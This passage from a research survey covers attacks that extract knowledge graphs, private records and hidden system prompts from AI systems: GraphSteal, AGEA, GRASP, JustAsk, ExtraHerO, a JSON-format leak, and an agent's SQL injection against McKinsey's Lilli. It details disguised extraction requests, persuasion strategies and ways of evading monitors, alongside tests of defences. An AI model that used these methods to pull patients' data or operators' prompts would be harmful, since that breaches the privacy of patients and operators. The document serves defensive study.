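In *GraphSteal*, Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) choose questions by following the links between entities. To recover a whole graph, their program keeps a queue of entities it has found but not yet queried. It queries the first, adds any new neighbours to the end, and moves on to the next. This is breadth-first search, the order used in the hospital example. To find facts about one patient, the program instead uses depth-first search, following the most promising link from each answer towards that patient. Some of their example questions, such as a request for a patient's clinical summary, could come from a clinician.

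Gu and colleagues tested GraphSteal on pieces of two graphs, one of hospital records from MIMIC-IV and one of general knowledge from Freebase. The targets were LightRAG and Think-on-Graph, in which the model moves through the graph step by step. With GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, GraphSteal recovered between 89 and 96 percent of the entities. It recovered about 71 percent from Microsoft GraphRAG on the hospital records. The researchers attribute the lower figure to GraphRAG's summaries of groups of entities, which leave out some individual links.

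Freebase is public, so some of what the program recovered may have come from the models' training data rather than the graph. Patient numbers in the hospital records would be much harder to guess.

Breadth-first search recovered more of the graph than depth-first search or a random walk did with the same number of questions. Gu and colleagues explain that several paths often lead to the same entity, so a breadth-first questioner that misses it once may find it again. In depth-first search, one invented entity can misdirect all the later questions.

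Recovery fell as the graphs grew. On the hospital records, it dropped from 92 percent of entities in graphs of 100 to 500 entities to 64 percent in those with more than 5,000. The two limits that Gu and colleagues state help to explain this:

- **Too many neighbours.** If an entity has more links than fit in the model's input, the system cuts the list short. GraphSteal asks about each entity once, so it never sees the rest.
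- **Links below the cut-off.** The system retrieves only the $K$ highest-ranked links. GraphSteal has no way of changing its question to bring lower-ranked ones into the answer.

A busy ward might have links to hundreds of patients, and one question about the ward would reveal only some of those links. GraphSteal recovered 67 percent of entities in graphs where entities had 20 links on average, compared with 92 percent where they averaged five. Gu and colleagues propose asking about the same entity over several turns, but have not tested this.

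GraphSteal needed about 110 questions to recover 100 entities. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AGEA, a program designed to recover more entities with fewer questions. After each answer, AGEA decides whether to ask about a known entity or try a new topic. It calculates the answer's novelty, which is the share of entities and links in it that AGEA has not seen before. If an answer lists 12 items and three are new, its novelty is 0.25.

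AGEA averages the novelty of the last five answers. If the average is below a threshold, it tries a new topic. Otherwise it usually asks about a known entity, favouring those with many links. The threshold starts at 0.15 and falls to 0.025 over roughly the first 90 questions, so later on AGEA stays with known entities unless fewer than one item in 40 is new. It also tries a new topic at random, at first 30 percent of the time and eventually 5 percent.

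The table gives AGEA's results in percent, first for Microsoft GraphRAG and then for LightRAG. The questioner was GPT-4o mini and the target model was DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Source of the graph | Entities in the graph | Questions | Entities recovered | Links recovered | Listed links that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 1,415 / 1,799 | 1,000 | 87 / 96 | 80 / 96 | 61 / 98 |
| A book on farming | 1,705 / 2,021 | 1,000 | 85 / 88 | 84 / 87 | 77 / 97 |
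| 20 novels | 8,259 / 8,686 | 2,000 | 61 / 71 | 53 / 69 | 57 / 97 |

Almost all of this came from asking about known entities. On the medical graph in Microsoft GraphRAG, a version that asked only about known entities recovered 84 percent of entities and 75 percent of links, while a version that only tried new topics recovered 24 and 11 percent. In a graph, a known entity can lead directly to unknown ones, whereas in a document collection a questioner has to keep moving to new topics. Trying new topics mainly helped with accuracy. Without it, only 51 percent of the entities on AGEA's list were real, compared with 87 percent for the full version.

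Unlike ordinary questions, each of AGEA's questions ends with a command to list the retrieved entities and links in a fixed format. IKEA, whose questions contain no such command, recovered at most 8 percent of the links in the same tests. IKEA collects general knowledge and was not designed to recover exact names, so this result does not show that ordinary questions are harmless. But AGEA's recovery rates depend on the target obeying the command, and Yang and colleagues did not test any defences.

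### One entity in a defended system

Song and colleagues did test them. Their attack, GRASP, tries to recover the direct neighbours of one entity from a system whose prompt forbids it to reveal entities, relations or how they connect. If $E$ is the set of all links $(u, r, v)$, with $r$ the type of link between $u$ and $v$, the attack on entity $t$ aims to recover

$$E_t = \{(u, r, v) \in E \mid u = t \text{ or } v = t\}$$

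For Dr Osei, $E_t$ contains the links to Ward 4 and the drugs committee.

GRASP relies partly on trickery, disguising its request as a routine data-processing task. It also has the model return each link as a separate record with its own identifier, because models tend to mix records up. For example, a model given the facts that Dr Osei heads Ward 4 and Dr Lund heads Ward 7 may return that Dr Osei heads Ward 7. With the identifiers, 65 percent of the links GRASP extracted from GPT-4o mini were real, compared with 34 percent without them.

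The questioner begins by repeating one basic question. When that stops producing much, it switches between four types of question, which ask for:

- links related to a different subject
- more links of types it has already seen
- links of types it has not seen
- a few remaining links in which the model has high confidence

It chooses among them using a running average of new links per answer, $\mu = 0.6 \times \text{new links} + 0.4 \times \mu_{\text{previous}}$. When the average is above 2, it mostly looks for more of the same types. When the average is below 0.5, it becomes more likely to change the subject. Two consecutive answers with no new links reduce an average of 3 to 1.2 and then to 0.48, which is below that lower threshold. It also favours the types of question that have recently worked.

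Song and colleagues attacked 50 entities in each of two Microsoft GraphRAG graphs, again built from 5,000 Enron emails in one case and 5,000 medical dialogues in the other. They allowed up to ten questions per entity. The F1 scores below, out of 100, count a link only if its type, direction and both entities are correct. The second figure in each pair is the best score among six older attacks.

| Target model | Emails | Medical dialogues |
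|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6 / 38.1 | 51.4 / 29.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.2 / 0.4 | 63.1 / 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9 / 0.3 | 82.4 / 1.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.3 / 49.6 | 74.9 / 34.5 |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the older attacks almost completely, but GRASP worked better on these two models than on GPT-4o mini. Song and colleagues suggest that more capable models carry out the disguised task more accurately. For one patient in the medical graph, GRASP recovered every link, including those to the diagnosis and the doctor's name.

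The choice of follow-up questions contributed much less than the disguise and the identifiers. Against GPT-4o mini on the emails, asking three questions scored 63.2 and asking ten scored 65.6. Repeating the basic question without the four variants scored about 60.7, and choosing the variants at random scored 59.8, so the variants helped only when the questioner chose them based on recent results.

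GRASP can move through a graph by attacking each neighbour it finds in turn. Its F1 score fell to 52.5 for links two steps from the original entity and 33.8 at three steps, because early errors led to later ones. It also scored lower on a graph built from more than 50,000 emails, at 52.7 with GPT-4o mini and 70.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Deciding when to stop

GRASP stops early if another question is unlikely to reveal anything new. It estimates that likelihood with the Good-Turing method, a statistical technique for inferring from a sample how much remains unseen.

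Suppose recent answers have returned 40 links, counting repeats, and 10 of these links have appeared only once. Pick one of the 40 returns at random and imagine that it arrived last. It would have been new only if it did not appear among the other 39, which is true of 10 of the 40. If the next return behaves like the earlier ones, its chance of being new is therefore about

$$\hat{p}_0 = \frac{f_1}{R} = \frac{10}{40} = 0.25$$

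where $R$ is the number of returns and $f_1$ is the number of links seen exactly once. About a quarter of further returns should be new. If every link had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero.

GRASP does not stop on the basis of this share. It multiplies the share by the average number of returns per answer, $R/W$, where $W$ is the number of recent answers it is considering. The result is the number of new links it expects from the next question:

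$$\hat{y} = \frac{R}{W} \times \frac{f_1}{R} = \frac{f_1}{W}$$

If the 40 returns came from five answers, GRASP calculates an expected gain of $10/5 = 2$ new links and continues. Once it has at least five answers, it stops when the expected gain, $\hat{y}$, falls below 0.3. With five answers, this happens when at most one link has appeared only once. If those five answers had produced only four returns, including one link that appeared only once, the unseen share would still be 25 percent, but the expected gain would be $1/5 = 0.2$, so GRASP would stop.

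The estimate is rough because GRASP, in its later questions, asks the target system to leave out links it has already reported. If the system complies, repeats disappear and every link counts as seen once, so $\hat{y}$ becomes the recent average of new links per answer. The estimate also cannot account for links that the system never retrieves. In the email graph, 191 of the 634 links around the 50 entities never appeared in any attack's results. Most of these rarely appeared in the retrieved material, which is the cut-off problem that limits GraphSteal.

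### Which defences reduced recovery

The next table shows GRASP's F1 score on the emails, then the quality of the system's answers to 200 ordinary questions. Song and colleagues scored quality out of 100 by how much the answers' wording overlapped with that of reference answers.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini: recovery / quality | Qwen3 30B: recovery / quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 28.7 | 75.4 / 26.9 |
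| Prompt forbidding disclosure | 65.6 / 27.5 | 73.3 / 28.0 |
| Same prompt, plus a fixed refusal | 60.1 / 27.8 | 70.9 / 27.4 |
| Noise added to the model's token scores | not tested | 70.0 / 23.2 |
| Same identifier on every record | 47.0 / 27.7 | 58.4 / 28.3 |
| Decoy columns | 14.5 / 27.4 | 27.4 / 28.0 |
| Decoy columns and same identifier | 16.8 / 27.7 | 15.5 / 27.2 |

Instructions barely helped as a defence, and noise degraded the answers more than it hindered the attack. The most effective defence was decoy columns, which list false entities beside the real ones in the retrieved tables. The system prompt tells the model to ignore these columns in ordinary answers, but under attack the model often copies the false entities.

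The low scores overstate how well the decoys protect the graph. With both decoys and identical identifiers, GRASP still recovered 53 percent of the real links from Qwen3, but only 9 percent of the links it listed were real. An attacker who could check the listed links, perhaps with ordinary follow-up questions, might regain much of the lost accuracy. Song and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the decoys.

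They also tried monitoring the questions sent to GPT-4o mini. A classifier trained on older attacks had perfect validation accuracy but blocked only 26 percent of GRASP's questions, which lowered its score from 66.1 to 48.2. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocked 61 percent and lowered the score to 47.1. OpenAI's moderation service, designed to detect harmful content, blocked none. A limit on the rate and repetition of questions left the score at 65.2, because the attacker could mix in harmless questions.

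Restricting what the model receives worked better than most of these checks. Removing retrieved records that were only weakly related to the question lowered the score to 42.9, and masking names, email addresses and similar details lowered it to 40.5. Song and colleagues adjusted both filters so that answer quality fell by less than 7 percent. When Liu and colleagues made a relevance filter stricter by raising the similarity required for retrieval, both leakage and answer quality fell, and at a threshold of 0.8 the system retrieved almost nothing for most questions.

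In their tests, summarising the retrieved material before the model answered reduced leakage from random questions but failed against targeted ones, because a summary written for a question about one patient keeps the facts the attacker wants. Gu and colleagues limited the length of replies instead. Reducing the limit from 200 to 100 tokens noticeably lowered recovery from large graphs, but it also shortened legitimate answers, and an attacker could ask the system to continue.

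*Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) presents RelGuard, a defence that alters or removes some relations in the source documents before the operator builds the graph. RelGuard formally limits how well an attacker can distinguish one possible relation from another. In tests on three graph systems, it protected against two reconstruction attacks better than four existing defences and kept the answers more useful.

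*Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes AURA, which adulterates the graph so that a stolen copy is worth less to a rival, and reports no loss of fidelity in tests on four datasets. This protects against direct copying, but if the operator's own system still answers correctly, a questioner can keep collecting correct links from its answers.

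## Inferring the hidden instructions of chatbots and agents

A chatbot's answers can follow its system prompt without repeating any of it. A text-to-SQL system has to write real column names, but a chatbot told to be brief just gives short answers. A questioner can infer the instruction from this behaviour or ask for it outright, but in both cases it needs a way to check the result.

Klisura and Rios adapted their schema attack to a chatbot that plays a character. The target was the small model Phi 2, further trained on conversations in which each speaker has a persona, a short list of personal facts. The attack followed the same stages as before, starting with ten random strings and continuing with follow-up questions about details such as age, job and hobbies.

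They scored the guesses with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The follow-ups raised the score only from 0.499 to 0.535, but they helped a lot in the paper's example. The real persona has one brother and three sisters, loves dogs and lives in Alabama. The first guess was that the character values family and enjoys time with loved ones. The final guess included the love of dogs, the home in Alabama and an unspecified number of siblings.

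ROUGE-1 measures such differences poorly. Ten of the 15 words in the real persona reappear in the reconstruction, but four of those are "I", and "siblings" adds nothing to the score. Two unrelated personas written in this style would also share many words, and Klisura and Rios report no score for such a pair, so it is unclear how much of the 0.499 reflects a leak. The persona is also hardly a secret, since the chatbot's developers trained it to talk about the persona.

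### Choosing among fixed strategies

Zheng and colleagues asked for the instructions more directly. Their program, JustAsk (January 2026), uses an AI coding agent to ask the questions. The agent has 28 hand-written strategies, half of which use a single message and half a conversation. The strategies either disguise the request as another task or use familiar persuasion tactics, such as flattery.

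To choose a strategy $s$, JustAsk uses the upper confidence bound, a standard rule for choosing among options with unknown success rates:

$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2}$$

Here $\bar{r}_s$ is the strategy's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of attempts. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the agent uses a strategy more. Suppose it has made ten attempts with three strategies:

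| Strategy | Tries | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The agent picks C, even though C has never worked, because one failure is weak evidence. If C fails again, its total drops to 1.55 and the agent picks B next, which has 1.60.

A strategy that the agent has never tried has an infinite bonus. With 28 strategies and a budget of 20 attempts, an agent that followed the formula strictly would never try the same one twice. The published logs show repeats, so the program must have applied the formula more loosely.

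In the main experiment, a single request to describe themselves was enough to extract the hidden instructions from 33 of the 41 models, so the selection rule was rarely needed. Zheng and colleagues tested the rule separately on Claude Sonnet 4, using a system prompt they knew. The table shows how similar the best extraction was to the real prompt, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
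|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no strategies | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| JustAsk | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The plain request did best with three attempts. JustAsk was clearly ahead after five, but random choice had nearly caught up after ten. These figures also overstate how well any method that varies its approach would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best attempt by comparing it with the real prompt, which an attacker could not do.

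### When two extractions agree

For most of the 41 models, Zheng and colleagues had no real prompt for comparison, so they measured how well the extracted answers agreed with each other. They compared two answers obtained with the same strategy, then answers obtained with different strategies, and averaged the two similarities. They counted an average of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction. By this definition, JustAsk succeeded with all 41 models.

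The 100 percent success rate depends on the threshold of 0.7, which the team chose after examining the scores. The lowest score was 0.715. At a threshold of 0.80, the success rate would be 73 percent, and at 0.85 it would be 46 percent. The scores themselves are also in some doubt. According to a note on the full results, the team recorded same-strategy agreement for only two models and cross-strategy agreement for 32, but the table below the note has both figures for all 41.

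A more basic problem is that a model can repeat the same false claim. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one. StepFun's model Step3 named DeepSeek under three strategies and OpenAI under a fourth, but still scored 0.770. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training on text written by other companies' models. If so, the models were repeating something from their training, and the agreement measure counted it as a recovered system prompt.

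Answers can also agree simply because they are general. In the paper's worked example, two answers describe an assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest and that declines harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, but the same description would fit almost any commercial chatbot. Zheng and colleagues class 68 percent of their extractions as basic identity and generic guidelines. They don't report a comparison between the answers of different models, which would have shown how much similarity to expect from such boilerplate.

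Some of the models may not even have had a hidden prompt. JustAsk reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Developers who use a model this way normally supply the system prompt themselves. If they leave it out, the model may receive only the user's message, unless the provider adds its own instructions. Twenty-three of the 41 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a system prompt. The log of one attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 records that the model shared its principles but "denied verbatim document", which could mean either that it refused to reveal a prompt or that it had none to reveal.

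A simple control would be to run an open-weight model with an empty system prompt and attack it in the same way. If its answers agreed at 0.7 or more, the measure would have given a false positive, because there was no prompt to extract. Without that control, the experiment shows that 41 models describe themselves fairly consistently, but not that JustAsk extracted their system prompts.

### Cases with a known prompt

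The evidence is much stronger where the real instructions are available for comparison. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hands parts of its work to subagents with their own instructions. Others had already recovered those instructions by decompiling the software (turning the distributed program back into readable code). JustAsk's version of the file-exploring subagent's prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled text. It included the rule that this subagent may read files but must not create, change or delete them, which a generic self-description would not contain.

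The coding agent disclosed its own instructions when asked directly, then helped to extract those of its subagents. This is strong evidence that models can reproduce their instructions when asked, but it provides little evidence about whether those instructions can be inferred from ordinary behaviour.

JustAsk also recovered real prompt text in two other checks. Its extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the prompt that the model's developer, xAI, had published, and reproduced some of the prompt's markup. Its extraction from Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool with public source code, scored 0.872. But its extraction from OpenAI's Codex CLI, whose prompt is also public, scored only 0.671, so the score of 0.94 is not typical.

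Zheng and colleagues defend agreement as a measure by citing its 0.94 correlation with similarity to the real prompt in conversations where they knew that prompt. This supports using agreement to judge progress when there is a prompt to find, but not when the model has none. They also acknowledge in their limitations that agreement is not accuracy.

### Telling the model to keep its instructions secret

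An operator can instruct a model to refuse to reveal its system prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested two such instructions on four models. One was a single sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The other, about 2,500 characters long, described JustAsk's whole range of strategies and gave the model a fixed refusal to use whenever it recognised one. The scores measure how similar the extracted text was to the prompt the researchers had installed.

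| Target model | No protection | One sentence | Attack-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The single sentence reduced the average score by 6.0 percent, and the attack-aware instruction reduced it by 18.4 percent. Because every score stayed above 0.5, Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information.

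The experiment lacks the baseline needed to support that conclusion. The researchers built the installed prompts from text that JustAsk had extracted from the same models earlier, and much of that text was general self-description. A model could therefore score well by describing itself as usual, even if it kept its instructions completely secret. If such a description scored 0.5, for example, the unprotected models would have leaked 0.219 above that baseline and the attack-aware ones 0.087, a reduction of 60 percent instead of 18. The true baseline is unknown, so the test does not show how well either instruction works.

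### What to measure in an agent's prompt

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer better measures in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. They study prompts that resemble programs, with descriptions of tools, step-by-step procedures and output formats. An agent that operates a phone or a browser also shows its user little text, so the questioner may see only what the agent clicks or types.

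Their attack, ExtraHerO, comes closer to the questioning loop than JustAsk does. It starts with a blank template for a typical system prompt, with sections for the role, workflow, tools and constraints, and works through them one by one. After each answer, one language model updates the reconstruction and describes what is still missing, and another writes a follow-up question about that gap.

ExtraHerO also has a rule for detecting invented content. It tracks how many new words each answer adds to the reconstruction, as a share of the distinct words already there. Once the description of what is missing stops changing, ExtraHerO stops if this share is low. If the share is still high, it treats the answers as invented and restarts from a different angle. The best threshold in tests was 0.15, or 15 new words for a reconstruction of 100 distinct words.

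Li and colleagues use an example to show why word overlap fails. The real instruction tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A false version, which tells the agent to refuse all three tasks, scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, while a reworded version that keeps the meaning scores 27.

Their alternatives measure different kinds of success:

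- **Sentence similarity** compares the meaning of the two texts through their embeddings, as JustAsk's scores do.
- **Structural keyword matching** is the share of the real prompt's tool names, roles, specialist terms and constraints that appear in the reconstruction. A language model draws up the list.
- **Functionality** measures whether a model behaves the same way with the reconstruction as with the original.
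- **Adversarial utility** is the increase in the success rate of a later attack when the attacker has the reconstruction.

Sentence similarity can be almost as misleading as word overlap. One test prompt made the target a warehouse stock-control assistant with three functions and a rule to forecast demand if fewer than ten units remained. ExtraHerO recovered all of this. An older attack got only a blank report form and a note that the assistant lacked the information to fill it in. ExtraHerO's result scored 85 for similarity and the older attack's scored 83, but their keyword scores were 100 and 43.

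Keyword matching measures only recall, so it does not penalize added content. ExtraHerO's version of the warehouse prompt scored 100 even though it gave the assistant several duties that were not in the original, including regulatory compliance.

Across 150 prompts installed in GPT-4o, an older model, ExtraHerO recovered 31 percent of the keywords on average, compared with 20 percent for the best of five rival methods. Three of the rivals, which mostly asked the chatbot to describe itself and inferred the prompt from its replies, recovered between 0.3 and 10 percent. They are the closest test here of inference without a direct request, but they used very few questions, so a method that asked more questions might do better.

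For the six agents, the attacker controlled a web page that displayed the questions and collected whatever the agent typed into a text field. ExtraHerO's keyword scores ranged from 4 percent for SeeAct, a web agent, to 77 percent for MobileAgent. The similarity scores were much closer, at 0.78 for SeeAct and 0.82 for MobileAgent. An extracted prompt can therefore score 0.78 on similarity while missing nearly every specific term in the original, which is a further reason to doubt JustAsk's threshold of 0.7.

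How well refusal instructions appear to work also depends on the measure. When Li and colleagues told the chatbot not to reveal its prompt, ExtraHerO's sentence similarity fell only from 81.4 to 72.6, but its keyword score fell from 49.9 to 14.6. The chatbot still revealed its general purpose but withheld most of the details. None of the attacks had been adapted to this defence, so an attacker who adapted one might recover more.

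The evidence that extracted prompts help attackers is less convincing. Attempts to hijack the chatbot worked 13 percent of the time without an extracted prompt and 77 percent of the time with one extracted by ExtraHerO. But they also worked 54 percent of the time with the output of the crudest attack, which had recovered only 17 percent of the keywords. The hijacking message was worded differently when it included an extracted prompt, and that alone may explain much of the increase.

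### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

Operators who cannot be sure that their instructions will stay hidden are safer putting nothing secret in them, as OWASP advised in its 2025 guidance. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who discovers the limit gains very little if the bank's payment software enforces it. But if only the chatbot enforces it, anyone who can trick the chatbot can exceed the limit, even without having read the prompt. OWASP therefore recommends running permission checks in ordinary software outside the model and storing passwords and access keys where the model cannot read them.

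OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of its list on 3 August. According to SC Media, the advice now covers all hidden context, including tool descriptions and internal policies as well as the system prompt. Developers should assume that users can discover any of it, and should not rely on it alone to enforce a rule.

Zheng and colleagues first planted fake access keys in their test prompts, but dropped the idea because the keys "proved impractical to extract" and because such keys rarely appear in real prompts. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence that a key is safe in a prompt, whereas a key kept out of the model's input cannot leak from its answers.

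Some operators have other reasons for secrecy. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed system prompts from 88 commercial products and found that about 40 percent of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, such as never to admit to being an AI. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to protect their designs, and propose that independent auditors examine the prompts in confidence. Operators whose prompts contain nothing embarrassing can also publish them, as xAI did with Grok.

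Moving a rule out of the prompt does not necessarily keep it secret. The clinic could remove its waiting-list rule from the prompt and have the booking software calculate each patient's place. No attack on the system prompt would then reveal the rule. But patients who miss an appointment would still move down the list, and a questioner who asked about enough of them could work out the rule.

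## Two tests on company systems: output formats and error messages

Most of the experiments described so far used systems the researchers had set up themselves. In 2026, two security companies reported tests of systems that other companies had built. Quarkslab tested a customer-support assistant, and CodeWall tested Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. Both systems revealed their structure through output that their builders probably hadn't thought of as an answer. The support assistant did so when the testers asked for a different output format, and Lilli did so through its database error messages.

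### A support assistant that replied in JSON

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes Quarkslab's test of an unnamed customer's pre-release version of the assistant. The team made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself, and all failed. Some of them hid the request inside a genuine support question, while others gave the assistant a role or included fake debugging records.

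The team then tried asking only for a particular output format. Attempt 130 failed too, but attempt 131 produced the first leak. The team went on to uncover the router that passes each question to a specialised agent, the agents themselves, and the tools they use. It also obtained the output of the assistant's safety classifier and internal procedures written for support staff, but never the system prompt.

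The format was JSON, which programs use to exchange data as named fields. El Yadini illustrates the leak with a question about an insurance claim. The assistant first answers in ordinary sentences. When the user asks again and requests raw JSON, it returns all the data it received from the claims tool.

The invented clinic's booking assistant could leak in the same way. Suppose a patient asks for an appointment and the booking tool returns this record to the model:

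`{"next_slot": null, "waitlist_open": true, "missed_appointments": 2, "priority": 0.31, "source": "triage_rules_v4"}`

When the assistant answers in prose, it says that the month is full and offers the waiting list, which uses two of the five fields. If the patient asks for the same answer as raw JSON, the model may copy all five. The patient then learns from one reply that the clinic counts missed appointments and ranks its patients, which the earlier questioner needed several rounds to find out.

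A model instructed to refuse questions about itself has no obvious reason to refuse this one, because the patient asked about an appointment. According to El Yadini, a safeguard in the system prompt applies to the question but does not check the answer. The system prompt probably stayed hidden because a request for another format changes how the model presents the material for its answer, which does not include the prompt.

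### How much of the questioning was automated

Quarkslab used PyRIT, an open-source testing tool, to send series of prompts and hold longer conversations. The team inspected the responses for signs of misbehaviour, then repeated promising requests by hand in fresh sessions until they worked reliably. Repetition was needed because a model may refuse a request twice and comply the third time. Once the team had found the format trick, a small script collected the knowledge base one subject at a time.

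PyRIT can have a language model write each message, but El Yadini, in describing the tools, does not say whether it did so here. A person may well have thought of the decisive change, from asking about the assistant to asking for a format. The test is therefore better evidence of an exploitable leak than of what an automated questioner can discover.

Quarkslab's published demonstration uses a simplified mock-up to keep the customer's details confidential. The mock-up imitates the assistant of an invented health insurer and has a router, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier and just four internal procedures. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab did not know which model the customer used. Its web service passes on whatever the model writes. El Yadini says the demonstration shows the mechanism but not the success rates of the real test.

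A model asked for internal data in JSON might invent plausible fields. Getting the same answer repeatedly would not prove it true, since some models in Zheng and colleagues' experiment consistently named the wrong developer. Quarkslab can settle this doubt for the mock-up by comparing the answers with what the tools returned, but only the customer can make that comparison for the real assistant.

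### Approved fields and filtered replies

El Yadini argues that only filtering the output reliably fixes the problem. An operator can also act earlier, by removing fields the model does not need before it receives the data. If the clinic's software passed on only `next_slot` and `waitlist_open`, the model could not reveal the other three fields in any format. In Quarkslab's test, this would have protected surplus fields in the tools' results and the descriptive data attached to retrieved documents, but not the names of the tools, which a model needs in order to call them, or the text of any procedure the assistant has to consult.

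The software around the model can also include only approved fields in each reply. *API 03:2023*, a guide to a common flaw in web services, describes a service without such a list of fields that sends a complete stored record and relies on the web page to hide the sensitive parts. Anyone who contacts the service directly receives the whole record. Quarkslab's customer had a small leak of this kind, which a list of approved fields would have prevented. The assistant's answers included an identifier beginning `lc_run--`, which revealed that the developers had used LangChain, an open-source framework for building such assistants.

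The list of approved fields would not have stopped the main leak if the model wrote the JSON inside the text of its reply, because that text is an approved field. The software also has to check the text. It could reject any structured data, which would barely affect a support chat. But a check that looked only for JSON would miss the same information in a table or a list, so it should also search for the names of agents, tools and classifier labels, all of which the operator knows. Together, these checks would have blocked most of the information Quarkslab obtained.

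The internal procedures are harder to protect. A filter can block long passages copied from them, but the paraphrased answers IKEA obtained got past such a filter in Wang and colleagues' tests. El Yadini's confidence in output filtering therefore seems too high where content matters more than wording. If customers must not know a procedure's contents, the operator should keep it out of the assistant's document collection.

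Another reason to protect the classifier's output is that an attacker who can see a message's rating can reword the message until the rating improves. According to CodeWall, database errors gave its agent similar feedback at McKinsey.

### Fifteen rounds of error messages

More than 40,000 McKinsey employees have access to Lilli, which combines a chatbot with a search of the firm's documents. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (2026), CodeWall describes how its autonomous agent attacked Lilli on 28 February. CodeWall says that within two hours, and without a login, the agent could read and change the entire production database. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in tokens.

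The agent sent its requests to the software behind the chatbot, not to the chatbot. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, addresses where the software accepts requests from other programs. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches in the database.

Suppose a request to save a search contains a field called `term` with the value "steel prices". Well-written software sends the value to the database separately from the SQL, so the database cannot mistake it for a command. CodeWall says that Lilli's software did this for values but pasted field names into the query itself. Anyone who could choose a field name could therefore inject SQL. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the usual protection for values does not cover table and column names.

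CodeWall's agent noticed the flaw because Lilli's error messages repeated field names exactly as the agent had sent them. ZAP, a widely used security scanner, had missed it. Such messages help the sender plan the next request. For example, if someone misspells `term` as `trem` and the database replies that the table `search_log` has no column `trem`, the sender learns the table's name and that the software treats field names as columns.

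CodeWall reports that the agent went through 15 such rounds, with each error revealing a little more about the query until real data began to arrive. The loop is the same as in the clinic example, with error messages in place of answers. Unlike the clinic questions, these requests should look suspicious in a log, because an ordinary user of Lilli has no reason to send malformed field names.

### How much data the agent accessed

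CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million document passages. It also says the agent found 95 sets of system prompts and model settings. The agent could change the database that held the system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's instructions for every user.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that there was a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey investigated with an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised party, had accessed client data or confidential client information.

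Both accounts could be true. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, criticizes CodeWall for blurring the difference between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. The large figures may count database rows that the agent never read. In its statement, McKinsey addresses only client information and does not deny that the agent saw employees' account details or system prompts. CodeWall says the agent did read individual employees' search histories.

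The figure for files is the most doubtful. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes a list of 728,000 file names, and a person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall said its agent had automatically stopped trying to access files after discovering the problems. File names can still be sensitive, since they may identify a client or a deal, but leaking them is a much smaller leak than leaking the documents.

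Kiledjian notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and doubts that two hours and 15 rounds would be enough for full access. Blind SQL injection is slow because the attacker cannot see the results of a query and has to infer them piece by piece. CodeWall calls its rounds blind, but an agent that receives detailed errors is not fully blind. CodeWall also says only that data began to arrive after 15 rounds, not that the agent had finished exploring the database by then. Fifteen rounds seem plausible for working out the structure of one query.

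CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in the story. Price told The Stack that McKinsey had proofread and amended the post before publication. This makes it unlikely that CodeWall invented the whole story, but it does not mean that McKinsey accepts the figures. Both Kiledjian and D'Angelo find the attack technically credible. McKinsey has not described the flaw publicly, so CodeWall is the only source for the role of the error messages.

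### Uninformative errors and the underlying repair

The weakness is old. MITRE's *CWE-209*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that a failed SQL injection can produce an error message that exposes the query and helps the attacker refine the next attempt. MITRE advises developers to show users as little detail as possible and to log anything more. OWASP's *Handle all Errors and Exceptions* also recommends generic messages without debugging information.

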